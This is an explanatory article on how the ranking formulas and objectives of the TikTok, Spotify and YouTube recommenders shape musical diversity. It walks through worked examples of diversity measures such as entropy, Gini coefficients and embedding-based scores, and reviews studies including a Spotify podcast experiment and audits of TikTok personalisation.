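# How the ranking targets of TikTok, Spotify and YouTube shape musical diversity

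## How the three platforms choose what to play

TikTok, Spotify and YouTube each use a recommender system, software that picks a few items from a huge stock to show or play to one person at a given moment. TikTok is an app for short videos, many of which include a song. Its main screen, the For You feed, shows a stream of videos selected by the recommender system. The Chinese company ByteDance built TikTok and in July 2026 still held 19.9 per cent of the venture that runs it in the United States, according to Techdirt. Spotify is an audio streaming service where listeners choose songs themselves or play ready-made playlists. YouTube, which Google owns, hosts videos of every length, from music clips to whole concerts.

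When a committee of the British parliament looked into the economics of streaming, several submissions warned that recommendation algorithms could reduce discovery, make tastes more alike and weaken artists who release their own work. A government body then commissioned a literature review, *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production* (Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues, 2023), which found very little public research on how music recommenders actually operate, as opposed to idealised models of them. Talking about "the algorithm" also obscures differences between the three platforms, which rank different items, for different purposes, and for people who are listening in different ways.

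### From catalogue to queue

The big platforms build their recommenders similarly. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the common design from company posts, papers by platform employees, press investigations and leaks. Software first removes items that break the platform's rules. It then retrieves a few hundred candidates, predicts how the user would respond to each, combines the predictions into one score per item, and assembles a list.

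A little-known band from Recife, Brazil, might release a three-minute dance song with an accordion lead. If a listener in Lisbon who has never heard of the band plays a Brazilian music video on YouTube that evening, what has to happen for the new song to play next?

The Recife song has to get into the pool of candidates. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes this step on YouTube as a cut from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, which only quick and rather crude methods can manage. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019), a paper by Google engineers, describes several methods that run side by side. One matches the topic of the video now playing. Another looks for videos that people have often watched together with it. A third uses the listener's viewing history. The system then pools their results. If none of the methods finds the Recife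 song, no later stage can recommend it, however much the listener would have enjoyed it. A new song by an unknown band is at a disadvantage at this step because hardly anyone has watched it together with other videos.

For each video that gets through, a larger model estimates how the listener would respond. It uses the video's title, thumbnail and audio, along with the listener's device and location and the time of day. It produces several separate estimates, such as the chance of a click, the time the listener would spend watching, the chance of a like and the chance that the listener dismisses the video. The model is trained on logs of what earlier viewers did.

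Separate numbers do not yet give an order, so the system has to combine them. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is a predicted response and each w is the importance that the platform attaches to it. Suppose the unknown Recife song competes with a hit that the listener has played many times (the numbers are invented). The model gives the hit a 70 per cent chance of a full viewing and a 2 per cent chance of a like, and gives the Recife song 45 and 8 per cent. If a full viewing counts 1 and a like counts 3, the hit scores 0.76 and the Recife song 0.69, so the hit ranks higher. If a like counts 5, the Recife song ranks higher, with 0.85 to the hit's 0.80. The change in weight reverses the ranking even though the predictions stay the same. Real formulas have more terms, and some combine them differently. Zhao and colleagues multiplied their weighted predictions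 together instead of adding them, and tuned the weights by hand. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) says that how a platform computes its weights is key to the platform's success.

Up to this point the software has scored each video separately, so the ten highest-scoring videos could all be accordion songs. A last step, re-ranking, adjusts the list as a whole. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives a commercial reason for adding variety: a less varied list may be more engaging in the short term but make the service worse for people over a longer period. Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube has experimented with limiting the number of closely similar videos in any stretch of the list. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommender design, lists variety, fairness and monetisation as aims of re-ranking.

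Variety comes in so late partly to limit computation. Zhao and colleagues write that methods that compare videos in pairs or whole lists could improve diversity but need many more calculations per request, so the team scored each video separately.

The song would spread differently on the other two platforms because their ranking unit, the item the software scores and orders, is different. TikTok ranks videos, and the Recife song may be the soundtrack to hundreds of them, including dances, recipes and pet videos. The song affects the ranking only through those videos. In its introduction to its recommender, TikTok lists the soundtrack among the inputs and a tap on the soundtrack among the responses the system predicts. If several top-scoring videos use the same sound, the system may replace some of them with others. This keeps the listener in Lisbon from hearing the song repeatedly in one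 session, but it does not limit how many other people hear it.

Spotify usually chooses individual tracks, though on the home screen it can also choose whole playlists. *Humans + Machines*, a post by Spotify's engineers, describes ordering tracks so that they flow and make an enjoyable listening session (one unbroken period of use, from opening the app to leaving it). In such a session, the accordion song has to suit the listener and also fit well with the tracks before and after it.

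### Four meanings of "objective"

A platform's "objective", or what it optimises for, can mean the company's goal, the response that a model predicts, the formula that combines the predictions, or the metric engineers use to decide whether to keep a change.

Company goals tend to be broad. In a statement it updated in March 2026, Spotify says it aims to connect everyone with what they love and help them discover something new. It adds that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence recommendations in some cases. Companies also set narrower internal targets. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was tracking total time on site and "quality watch time", and that these two measures influenced a lot besides the recommender.

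A model can't learn "what they love" directly, so engineers choose proxies, which are measurable signals, such as a like or a minute watched, that stand in for what the platform wants. In Zhao and colleagues' paper, each "objective" is the prediction of one kind of behaviour. They acknowledge that this method is imperfect, since a user can click on something and end up not liking it.

YouTube has changed its proxies for viewer satisfaction more than once because they proved unreliable. In a 2021 post on its recommender, the company explained that it had relied on clicks until 2011, when it learned that people who clicked on a title promising Wimbledon highlights did not necessarily find any. It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But watch time does not distinguish time that viewers consider well spent from time they regret. YouTube therefore asks some viewers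 to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only four and five as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings that everyone else would have given. The problem is, if anything, worse for music, because a song may play to the end with nobody listening.

With several proxies in hand, engineers need one number to push upwards. This is the objective function: the quantity that they train or tune a recommender to make as large as possible. YouTube used to rank with a hand-designed formula whose settings an automatic search adjusted. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe its replacement, which learns from the paths that viewers take through the site. In simplified form it scores each video as

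score = P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

P(click) is the probability that a viewer who looks at the video will click on it, and P(leave) is the probability that they will abandon the page. Lift is the viewer's predicted satisfaction from future use of YouTube after a click, minus their predicted satisfaction if they leave the page without clicking. The subtraction matters because someone who leaves may well return through the home page or a search and be happy there.

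Whether a new formula reaches the public depends on another metric, which engineers choose and measure in an A/B test. They divide users at random into two groups, give one the existing system and the other the changed one, and compare the results. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. Wu and colleagues ran their tests for about a week, using a measure of long-term, cumulative user satisfaction. The first version of the new formula beat the old one by 0.21 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38), and YouTube launched it. That is a small gain, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

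Test results also flow back into the formula. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, said that live tests constantly led them to retune the final ranking objective, which was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression, in a passage that Tubefilter (2017) quoted. (An impression is one display of a video to one user.)

A change to the ranking formula can look like an improvement on one page while lowering satisfaction across YouTube. Wu and colleagues tested removing the subtraction from their formula, so that the score ignored what viewers would do after leaving the page. Satisfaction from the page's own recommendations rose by 0.2 per cent, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 per cent.

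None of this guarantees that a company measures musical variety. Wu and colleagues' system maximises satisfaction while trying to keep secondary measures above set levels, but the paper does not name those measures. Under fixed weights, a change to the model's architecture moved one of them by 13.15 per cent, compared with 1.46 per cent once the system could adjust its own weights. If a company does not measure variety, it could fail to notice a similarly large shift in it.

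### The platforms side by side

The three recommenders share a general design, and much of the difference between them lies in how people listen. TikTok's feed plays one video after another to someone who is looking at the screen. Spotify's Taste Profile feature lets listeners see and correct the company's picture of their taste, and Spotify illustrates it with examples such as upbeat tracks for a morning workout. YouTube creates a ranking when someone opens the app or turns on a television, according to remarks by YouTube director Todd Beaupré reported by PPC Land.

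| | TikTok | Spotify | YouTube | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking unit | Short video that carries a song | Track; on the home screen also a playlist | Video, including long ones | Official statements; company papers for YouTube |
| Source of revenue | Mainly advertising | Subscriptions and advertising; commission on some promoted songs | Advertising and subscriptions | Official statements for Spotify's commission and YouTube's advertising; otherwise general knowledge |
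| Main signals | Viewing time, finishing, skipping, likes, shares, comments | Searching, listening, skipping, saving | Clicks, watch time, survey ratings, likes, dislikes, shares | Official statements; also a leaked document for TikTok and company papers for YouTube |
| Usual listening situation | Scrolling a feed, eyes on the screen | Playing a run of tracks, often during another activity | Picking a video from the home page or letting "Up Next" suggest one | Official statements, plus inference from how the apps work |

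None of the three companies has published its full formula. The leaked TikTok document contains only a simplified version, a weighted sum of predicted responses. YouTube says it doesn't follow a set formula because the importance of each signal varies with the viewer. Shares, for example, count for little from someone who shares everything. Spotify also says that the importance of its inputs may vary over time. It says the most important input is the listener's "taste profile", its running estimate of what that person likes.

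Official statements are decent evidence that a signal exists but poor evidence of how much it counts. TikTok gave slightly more detail than most in a 2020 post, saying that finishing a longer video weighs more than the viewer and creator being in the same country. *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, also describes a feed that infers taste from behaviour such as how long someone watches, which leaves users with less explicit control. Thorburn and colleagues, who drew partly on leaks, report that TikTok prioritises time in the app and retention (whether users come back). Neither of TikTok's own accounts mentions retention. The 2020 post also predates the American venture, so it may not describe what users in the United States get now.

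### Why the effects are ecological

A recommender's choices for one listener can also affect what other people hear and what musicians write. Spotify's engineers write that listening, skipping and saving help train the recommendation engine as well as updating the individual's taste profile, so one person's listening slightly changes what others hear. The models then learn partly from their own earlier choices. Zhao and colleagues note that a user may click on a video just because it ranked high, and that a model trained on such clicks inherits the previous system's bias, creating a feedback loop. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reached the conclusion stated in its title by simulating this process. Musicians respond too, since they can see which songs do well and write their next ones accordingly. Hesmondhalgh and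 colleagues therefore treat algorithms as systems in which people, organisations and technologies interact. Such changes can be called "ecological" because they affect the whole population of songs, listeners and musicians. They are also hard to detect in an ordinary A/B test. If the Recife song took off and a hundred bands bought accordions, their songs would enter the catalogue for both groups of users at once, and a comparison between the groups could miss the change entirely.

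## What musical diversity means and how it is measured

Whether the accordion craze would make music more diverse depends on what one counts. Someone who had only listened to fado might now hear a second kind of music, while a hundred bands that used to differ began to sound alike. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, interviewed people who work on recommenders at three Dutch public media organisations. Even in this small field, the interviewees had very different ideas of diversity. The researchers doubt that anyone will settle on a standard definition, and would rather the makers of each system explain what they mean by the word.

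For music streaming, it helps to keep six things apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example of an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | How varied the music is that one person hears | A fado fan starts playing accordion pop as well |
| Aggregate diversity | How varied the music is that all listeners together hear | Some listeners take up a style that nobody played before |
| Concentration | The share of all plays that goes to the most popular songs | One accordion hit takes plays from hundreds of smaller songs |
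| Novelty | Music that a given listener has not played before, whatever its age | A teenager discovers accordion records from 1974 |
| Freshness | Recently released music, whether or not the listener knows the artist | A fan plays a favourite band's new single all week |
| Difference between countries | How little the music heard in one country overlaps with the music heard in another | The Portuguese and Brazilian charts come to share fewer songs |

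### Entropy and the effective number of styles

The number of styles that someone plays is a poor measure of variety, because a style played once counts as much as a style played every day. Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. If p₁ is the share of a listener's plays that goes to the first style, p₂ the share that goes to the second, and so on, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

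where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when every play goes to one style and highest when all styles get equal shares. It measures how uncertain one would be about the style of a play picked at random.

Uncertainty is not quite the same as variety, though. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, a paper written for ecologists, points out that a community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as a community of eight. Its entropy is not twice as high: with logarithms to base two, it goes from 3 to 4. Jost's remedy is to convert entropy to an "effective number":

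D = exp(H)

D, the effective number of styles, is the number of equally common styles that would produce the same entropy as the observed mix. A listener who divides their plays equally between two styles has an effective number of 2. If 90 per cent of the plays go to one style and 10 per cent to the other, the effective number is 1.4.

The result also depends on whether one counts plays or tracks. *Familiarizing with Music* (Moscati, Afchar and colleagues, 2025), a study of users of the French streaming service Deezer, counted each track once per listener who knew it, however often they played it. A listener who plays one pop song a hundred times and one jazz, one metal and one classical track once each has an effective number of 4 genres when counting tracks, but only 1.2 when counting plays.

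Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions. For example, four listeners might each divide their time equally between samba and fado. If one later plays only samba, another only fado, the third only techno and the fourth only metal, each listener hears fewer genres than before, but the group as a whole hears more.

| Effective number of styles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
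| Individual diversity | 2 | 1 |
| Aggregate diversity | 2 | 4 |
| Aggregate divided by individual | 1 | 4 |

A recommender can make each listener's music more varied while making the whole group's music less varied. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four users who each consume a different item (A, B, C or D) until a recommender leads them all to consume A and B. Individual diversity rises from 1 to 2, while aggregate diversity falls from 4 to 2. The reverse change would halve individual diversity and double aggregate diversity. Someone who complains that recommenders narrow people's taste and someone who replies that they broaden it may both be right, if one is talking about individuals and the other about the whole audience.

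The last row of the table measures how much the listeners differ from one another. Jost shows that, for effective numbers based on Shannon entropy, aggregate diversity always equals individual diversity multiplied by this difference. Individual diversity for a group is calculated by averaging the listeners' entropies and then converting the average to an effective number. The difference is 1 when everyone hears the same mix, and it equals the number of listeners when everyone counts equally and no two people share anything.

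The same calculation works for countries, using each country's listening in place of one person's. Suppose two countries each have 50 equally popular songs and none in common. Each has an effective number of 50 songs and the two together have 100, so the difference is 100 divided by 50, or 2, the correct value for two countries that share no songs. Dividing the raw entropies instead gives ln 50 / ln 100, or 0.85, which misleadingly makes the countries look 85 per cent alike. Jost uses the same numbers for birds in Costa Rica and Indonesia to warn that this common shortcut can make communities with no shared species appear nearly identical.

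### Concentration

The simplest way to measure concentration is to calculate the share of plays going to the top songs or artists. *Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) did this for a year of listening by 8,639 paying Deezer subscribers in France. The 73 most-played artists received a quarter of all plays, while the least-played artists, more than 160,000 of them, shared another quarter.

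A top share leaves out everything below the cut-off. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, summarises the whole list. Sort n songs from least to most played and call their numbers of plays x₁ to xₙ. Then

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / [n(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)] − (n + 1)/n

If four songs get ten plays each, G is 0. If three get one play each and the fourth gets 37, G is 0.68. On a long list, G is close to 1 when one song gets all the plays.

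The coefficient is very sensitive to songs that nobody plays. Adding four unplayed songs to the four with ten plays each raises G from 0 to 0.5, though nobody has changed what they listen to. Streaming catalogues hold tens of millions of songs, so a researcher who includes all of them will get a much higher figure than one who includes only the top thousand. Gini coefficients from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies include the same number of songs.

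Individual listeners may repeat songs often even when concentration is low. Villermet and colleagues measured repetition by dividing the number of different songs a person played by their total number of plays. Subscribers who relied heavily on playlists made by Deezer's editors repeated songs less than those who picked nearly everything themselves, but they also played more music by the most popular artists. The ratio tends to fall the more someone listens, because people play through their favourites and start again, so a fair comparison needs listeners with similar numbers of plays.

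### Novelty and freshness

A song can be new to the world or new to the listener. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers about the YouTube Music app, counts a song or album as a new release for seven days, and as a discovery if the user has never engaged with it on the platform. The two groups overlap, since a newly released song is usually a discovery as well. Once a fan has played it, though, it is no longer a discovery for that fan, even if it is still a new release. An obscure record from 1974 may be a discovery for nearly everyone, although it is no longer a new release.

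Freshness is easy to measure from a release date, although reissues and remasters complicate this. Measuring novelty requires a record of what the listener already knows. Moscati and colleagues used the first six months of each person's Deezer history as that record and counted discoveries only after it. But a streaming service has no record of what people have heard on the radio, on CD or on a competing service, so it can count music they have known for decades as a discovery. Novelty figures are therefore likely to be too high, especially for people who have only recently joined.

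Listening to unfamiliar music does not guarantee variety either. Someone who plays fifty techno tracks that are new to them discovers fifty tracks, but their effective number of styles is 1.

### Song embeddings and the generalist-specialist score

Entropy and the Gini coefficient depend on how people sort music into categories, and don't account for how similar those categories are. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) compares a person who alternates between two Beatles songs with one who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Both have an effective number of 2 when each song is its own category.

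A song embedding can measure the similarity between songs. It represents each song as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Spotify produced the 40-number vectors for Anderson and colleagues' study with word2vec, a method that engineers first developed for language, by treating playlists as texts and songs as words. The software repeatedly predicts a song from the songs around it in a playlist and adjusts the vectors to make its predictions more accurate. It was trained on more than 850 million playlists and needed no genre labels. After training, songs that tend to appear alongside the same other songs have similar vectors.

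The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The generalist-specialist score, or GS-score, uses these similarities to describe one listener. Waller and Anderson (2019), in *Generalists and Specialists*, devised it to study how widely people range across communities on the discussion site Reddit and projects on the coding site GitHub. Anderson and colleagues then applied it to music, to compare what Spotify's listeners choose for themselves with what the service chooses for them. If the listener has played songs with vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, w₁, w₂ and so on times, the first step is to find the average vector:

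m = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The score is the average similarity between the songs and m, again weighted by plays:

GS = [w₁ cos(v₁, m) + w₂ cos(v₂, m) + …] / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

A high score means low diversity. Specialists, whose songs all lie close to the average of those songs, have high scores, and generalists have low ones.

Suppose the two Beatles songs have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the funk song and the chant have a similarity of 0, and all the vectors have the same length (the numbers are invented). If each listener plays their two songs equally often, the Beatles fan scores 0.97 and the other listener 0.71. If the second listener plays the funk song nine times out of ten, their score rises to 0.91 because the average moves towards that song.

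There is some evidence that the score matches what people mean by a specialist. Waller and Anderson asked 144 people to compare a total of 1,807 pairs of Reddit users and say which user in each pair was more specialised. People agreed with the score's ranking more often when the gap in scores was bigger, with a correlation of 0.94. However, the participants did not judge any music. On Spotify, the score had a correlation of −0.77 with the entropy of listeners' genres. The correlation is negative, as expected, because the score falls as diversity rises, while entropy increases. The two measures usually agree, but there are many exceptions.

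Villermet and colleagues decided against using an embedding. They argue that distances based on use show well which songs are close neighbours, but don't mean much for songs that are far apart. It is unclear, for example, what it would mean for metal to be further from jazz than jazz is from classical music. They also point out that many people have several separate centres of taste. Someone who loves both metal and jazz has an average between the two, where there may be no songs they like. This person can get the same GS-score as someone whose songs are scattered loosely around a single centre.

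Moscati and colleagues combined the two approaches. They built an embedding from Deezer users' playlists, automatically grouped nearby songs into clusters, and calculated entropy over the clusters. They used clusters instead of user-written genre tags, which they considered noisy and open to vandalism. To check that the clusters corresponded to genres, they compared them with playlists compiled by Deezer's editors.

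### One genre from thirty countries, fifty songs from three labels

Whichever formula is used, the result in some cases depends on which feature of the music is measured. A listener who plays only hip-hop, in equal amounts from thirty countries, has an effective number of genres of 1 and an effective number of countries of 30. The GS-score could show this listener as either a specialist or a generalist, because an embedding built on playlists partly reflects the habits of the people who made them. If they mix Senegalese, Korean and French rappers freely, the songs will have similar vectors and the listener will look like a specialist. If most playlists contain songs in only one language, the same listening will look broad.

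A chart of fifty songs by fifty artists, all with the same number of plays, has a Gini coefficient of 0 and an effective number of songs of 50, so it appears as diverse as possible. But if two record labels released 24 of the songs each and a third released the other two, the effective number of labels is only 2.3. That would matter to a musician looking for a record deal, though perhaps not to a listener. The fifty songs could also share a tempo, a language and a producer, and none of these figures would show it.

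The meaning of a claim about diversity depends on what the researchers sorted the music by and whether they looked at individual listeners or all listeners together.

### The Spotify podcast experiment

Something like the four-listener example happened on Spotify in 2019. Holtz and colleagues, a team from MIT and Spotify, analysed an experiment that ran from 18 April to 2 May on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. All of them saw a row of ten podcasts, "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home screen. For a random group of slightly under half, a neural network picked the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country. Both rows were meant only to get people to play more podcasts.

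The personalised row did this better, with podcast streams per user 28.90 per cent higher than in the control group. Both figures were tiny, at roughly 0.10 streams per user against 0.08, because most people streamed no podcasts. The increase came entirely from more people trying podcasts. Holtz and colleagues report that about 6.5 per cent streamed at least one, compared with 4.8 per cent in the control group.

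The team measured individual diversity as the entropy of each person's streams across Spotify's thirteen podcast categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who streamed anything, average entropy was 0.620 in the control group and 0.071 (11.51 per cent) lower in the personalised group. Converted to an effective number of categories, the averages are about 1.86 for the control group and 1.73 for the personalised group, a difference of 7 per cent.

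The two groups of listeners compared here may have had different habits, because the personalised row drew in people who would otherwise have streamed nothing. The team therefore used a statistical model to estimate the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast whichever row they saw, and found almost the same fall, 11.29 per cent. Counting people who streamed nothing as having zero entropy turns the fall into a rise of 21.16 per cent, simply because more people in the personalised group listened to something.

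A bigger worry is that these figures are based on very few streams, about 1.6 on average for each person in the control group who streamed podcasts. A podcast can have several category tags, and the team divided each stream equally among them, so a single episode with four tags gives a listener an effective number of 4. Some of the fall may come from people streaming podcasts with fewer tags, rather than sticking to narrower subjects. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much.

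For aggregate diversity, they used a measure of how far each listener's mix of categories lies from the average mix:

intragroup diversity = average of [1 − cos(listener's mix, average mix)]²

In the four-listener example, this rises from 0 to 0.25. In the experiment, it was 0.710 in the control group and 0.753 in the personalised group, a rise of 5.96 per cent. It captures the difference between listeners, not the variety of everything they heard together. Both experimental values exceed the formula's maximum for thirteen categories, which is about 0.52, so the team may have calculated the measure differently from how they describe it. But a separate measure supports the direction of the result. The Gini coefficient for the thousand most-streamed podcasts was 0.642 in the personalised group and 0.692 in the control group, so plays were less concentrated in the personalised group.

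The rise is also partly due to the comparison. The control group's row offered the same ten podcasts to everyone of the same gender, age group and country, which is bound to make people's listening more alike. The experiment therefore shows what happens when personal recommendations replace a popularity list, not what people would have played without recommendations. Holtz and colleagues note that an earlier experiment, by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), found the opposite pattern. Its recommender left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher and reduced aggregate diversity. That study measured the diversity of sales instead of categories, and used a different algorithm in a different setting.

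This is only indirect evidence about music. The users were new to podcasts, whereas most people already have years of favourites when they join a music service. People replay songs far more often than podcast episodes, and they lose less time on a three-minute song they dislike. Podcast categories describe subjects, which have no obvious counterpart in musical style. The row also kept the same ten podcasts for the whole two weeks and disappeared once a user had played or followed one, so it could not develop the kind of feedback loop that can arise when a music recommender learns from each play.

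## TikTok: ranking videos that carry songs

TikTok's For You feed ranks videos, so a song can reach millions of people there without receiving a score of its own. The recommender in Spotify's podcast experiment, by contrast, ranked the podcasts themselves. A song's reach on TikTok depends partly on the software that decides who sees each video and partly on the users who choose songs for their videos. The best public evidence about the software is a document that a TikTok employee leaked in 2021.

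### One song, two scores

In December 2021 The New York Times reported on "TikTok Algo 101", which TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written for colleagues without a technical background. The newspaper did not publish the document, but a TikTok spokesperson confirmed that it was genuine, according to Gizmodo, which reproduced the formula from the Times report:

score = Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

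The Times did not define the symbols. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, plausibly interprets P and E as predictions of what a viewer will do and V as the value TikTok attaches to each action. If this inference is right, the formula is a weighted sum. The engineers wrote that the real equation was much more complicated but followed the same logic.

The engineers gave the company's ultimate goal as adding daily active users. The Times reported that the recommender pursues this goal by optimising two closely related measures, retention and time spent in the app. A flowchart in the document connected both measures to likes and comments, and to the quality of the videos, which TikTok judged by how often creators uploaded and whether they could make money. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) includes a chat message, revealed through lawsuits by American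 states, in which an employee also gave the goal as contributing to daily active users and retention. But the message was about a tool meant to reduce teenagers' use of the app (use fell from 108.5 to about 107 minutes a day), so it is evidence of the company's priorities, not of the formula.

To see how the formula affects a song, suppose two people use the accordion song from Recife in their videos. One films a short dance, and the other plays the song quietly under a one-minute recipe for fish stew. The table shows both videos' scores for the same viewer, using invented predictions and weights.

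| | Weight | Dance: prediction | Dance: points | Recipe: prediction | Recipe: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 3 | 10% | 0.30 | 4% | 0.12 |
| Comment | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Playtime | 0.02 per second | 12 seconds | 0.24 | 30 seconds | 0.60 |
| Play | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 | 70% | 0.35 |
| Score | | | 1.04 | | 1.17 |

The recipe ranks higher because the viewer will probably watch it for longer. If TikTok halved the weight on playtime, the dance would rank higher, scoring 0.92 to the recipe's 0.87. The viewer would then hear the song for about 12 seconds instead of 30, but at full volume and as the point of the video.

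The formula has no term for the song. A song can still affect a video's score, since TikTok lists sounds among the inputs to its predictions. For example, the model may predict that someone who always watches accordion videos to the end will finish another one. But a song can also do well because it accompanies a good recipe. Since predictions differ between viewers, the song has a separate score for each combination of video and viewer.

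The stated goals do not include musical variety, but the engineers did worry that viewers would get bored. According to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, they proposed a daily limit on videos with the same tags and considered mixing in videos the viewer would not ordinarily see. They also proposed showing more videos from creators the viewer seemed to like, which would tend to make the feed less varied.

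A limit on tags would affect a song much more if its videos shared the same tag. It would hold back the Recife song along with the dance if every video with the song carried that dance's tag, but would barely affect the song if it accompanied dances, recipes and pet videos with different tags.

### How users spread a song

A TikTok viewer who likes the music in a video can press a button marked "use this sound" and make a video with it. In *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, a study of far-right audio trends in Germany, Geboers and Bösch (2025) explain that every sound has a page that collects the videos using it. If someone uploads audio that is not in TikTok's library, the app registers it as an "Original Sound" under that person's user name, and others can reuse it in the same way. Viewers who can't identify a song often ask in the comments.

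TikTok ranks each creation (a user's video with a given song as its sound) separately, so a popular sound gets many chances to reach a large audience, even if the ranking does not favour the song itself. If each video independently has a 1 per cent chance of reaching a large audience, a song with a hundred creations has a 63 per cent chance of appearing in at least one video that does, compared with 1 per cent for a song with a single creation.

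Imitation and ranking are separate causes, and a simple product shows how they combine:

new creations per creation = viewers per creation × share of viewers who reuse the sound

The ranking mainly affects how many people see a video, and those viewers decide whether to reuse its sound. If each video reaches 2,000 people and one in 1,000 makes their own, each video leads to two more. Starting from a single video, the tenth round alone adds 1,024 new ones. If only one viewer in 4,000 makes a video, each video leads to half a video on average, and the song soon stops spreading. The recommender could prevent this by showing each video to 8,000 people, which brings the average back to two.

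These numbers are invented, and in reality both factors change as people tire of a song. The example still shows why a count of creations cannot explain a song's success. A song may have many creations because people find it easy to dance to or joke with, or because the recommender showed the early videos to unusually many people.

Geboers and Bösch's study offers some evidence that imitation can keep a sound circulating with little promotion from the feed. TikTok makes songs with hateful lyrics ineligible for personalised feeds, but the study found that such songs remained on the platform and could appear in search results because users had attached them to harmless trends. If TikTok removed a sound, people who had already heard it could upload it again under another name. Some sounds also came from events outside the app. In 2024, a group of young Germans on the island of Sylt chanted a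 xenophobic slogan to the tune of Gigi D'Agostino's "L'Amour Toujours". The news media spread the recording, and TikTok users turned it into new sounds.

The study examined how extremist material survived around two German state elections. It is some evidence that a sound can persist outside the feed, but it does not show how popular a song can become that way.

Reuse has mixed effects on diversity. It probably increases concentration, because people mostly copy sounds they have heard, and they are most likely to have heard the ones that many others already use. But users also slow songs down, speed them up and mix them with speech. If a researcher counts each version as a new song, the music looks more varied and less concentrated, even if everyone is listening to the same tune.

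### How much of the feed is personal

If TikTok showed everyone the same videos, a song that caught on would reach everybody. The more TikTok bases each feed on the viewer's own behaviour, the more easily different songs can become popular with different people.

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of the feed reflects a user's interests. The study analysed the first thousand videos in the viewing histories of 220 TikTok users who had donated their data. It counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions. For example, one of the previous fifty videos might have the same creator, or the user might have liked or watched to the end one of those fifty that shared a hashtag with it.

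A little over half of the videos met at least one condition. But unrelated videos can share a hashtag by chance, and when the team shuffled the videos among users, about 20 per cent still qualified. Vombatkere and colleagues therefore estimate that between 30 and 50 per cent of the videos were personalised. As a rough correction, if every personalised video meets a condition and a fifth of the others do so by chance, a raw share of 50 per cent means that 37.5 per cent are personalised.

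The raw share averaged 31 per cent in the least personalised quarter of users and 74 per cent in the most personalised quarter. The most personalised quarter liked 14 per cent of their videos, compared with 3 per cent in the least personalised, and also saw far more videos from creators they followed. The researchers concluded that likes and follows were the main drivers of personalisation. This is partly circular, because some of their conditions depended on likes and follows, so someone who likes more videos gives later ones more chances to match.

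The bigger difficulty for music is that the conditions concerned hashtags and creators. A dance, a recipe and a pet video by three different people could all use the accordion song and still count as unpersonalised, while a run of cooking videos could count as personalised even if each had a different song. The figure of 30 to 50 per cent therefore doesn't measure how varied the music in anyone's feed is.

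Vombatkere and colleagues' study is also hard to check. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat it and an earlier study by Boeker and Urman (2022), using automated accounts in January and February 2025. They could not get Vombatkere and colleagues' code, and TikTok changed its website several times while they were working. The effort took about nine person-months.

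Both earlier studies found that follows were especially influential, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video had the strongest effect, particularly when an account played it four times. In 2021, Wall Street Journal reporters ran more than a hundred automated accounts and also found that watch time was the most important signal. But when Mosnar's team requested its accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because the accounts had used the website instead of the phone app. This seriously weakens the team's result, because the recommender may never have taken those actions into account.

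In the tests where accounts had set interests, about 36 per cent of videos carried one of the chosen hashtags. Mosnar and colleagues consider this similar to the earlier range of 30 to 50 per cent. The agreement is weak evidence because the 36 per cent includes chance matches with hashtags such as "love", "fun" and "food", which appear in many feeds anyway.

The choice of measure also affected how much feeds seemed to differ between countries. Mosnar and colleagues compared American accounts with accounts that behaved identically but appeared to be in France, Romania or Ukraine. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, American accounts were 25 to 38 per cent similar to one another and roughly a tenth as similar to the foreign accounts. When a single partial match was enough, the figures were 80 to 90 per cent among American accounts and around 65 per cent for most comparisons across borders.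 Some of the gap may reflect language, since videos of the same dish can have different hashtags in French and Romanian.

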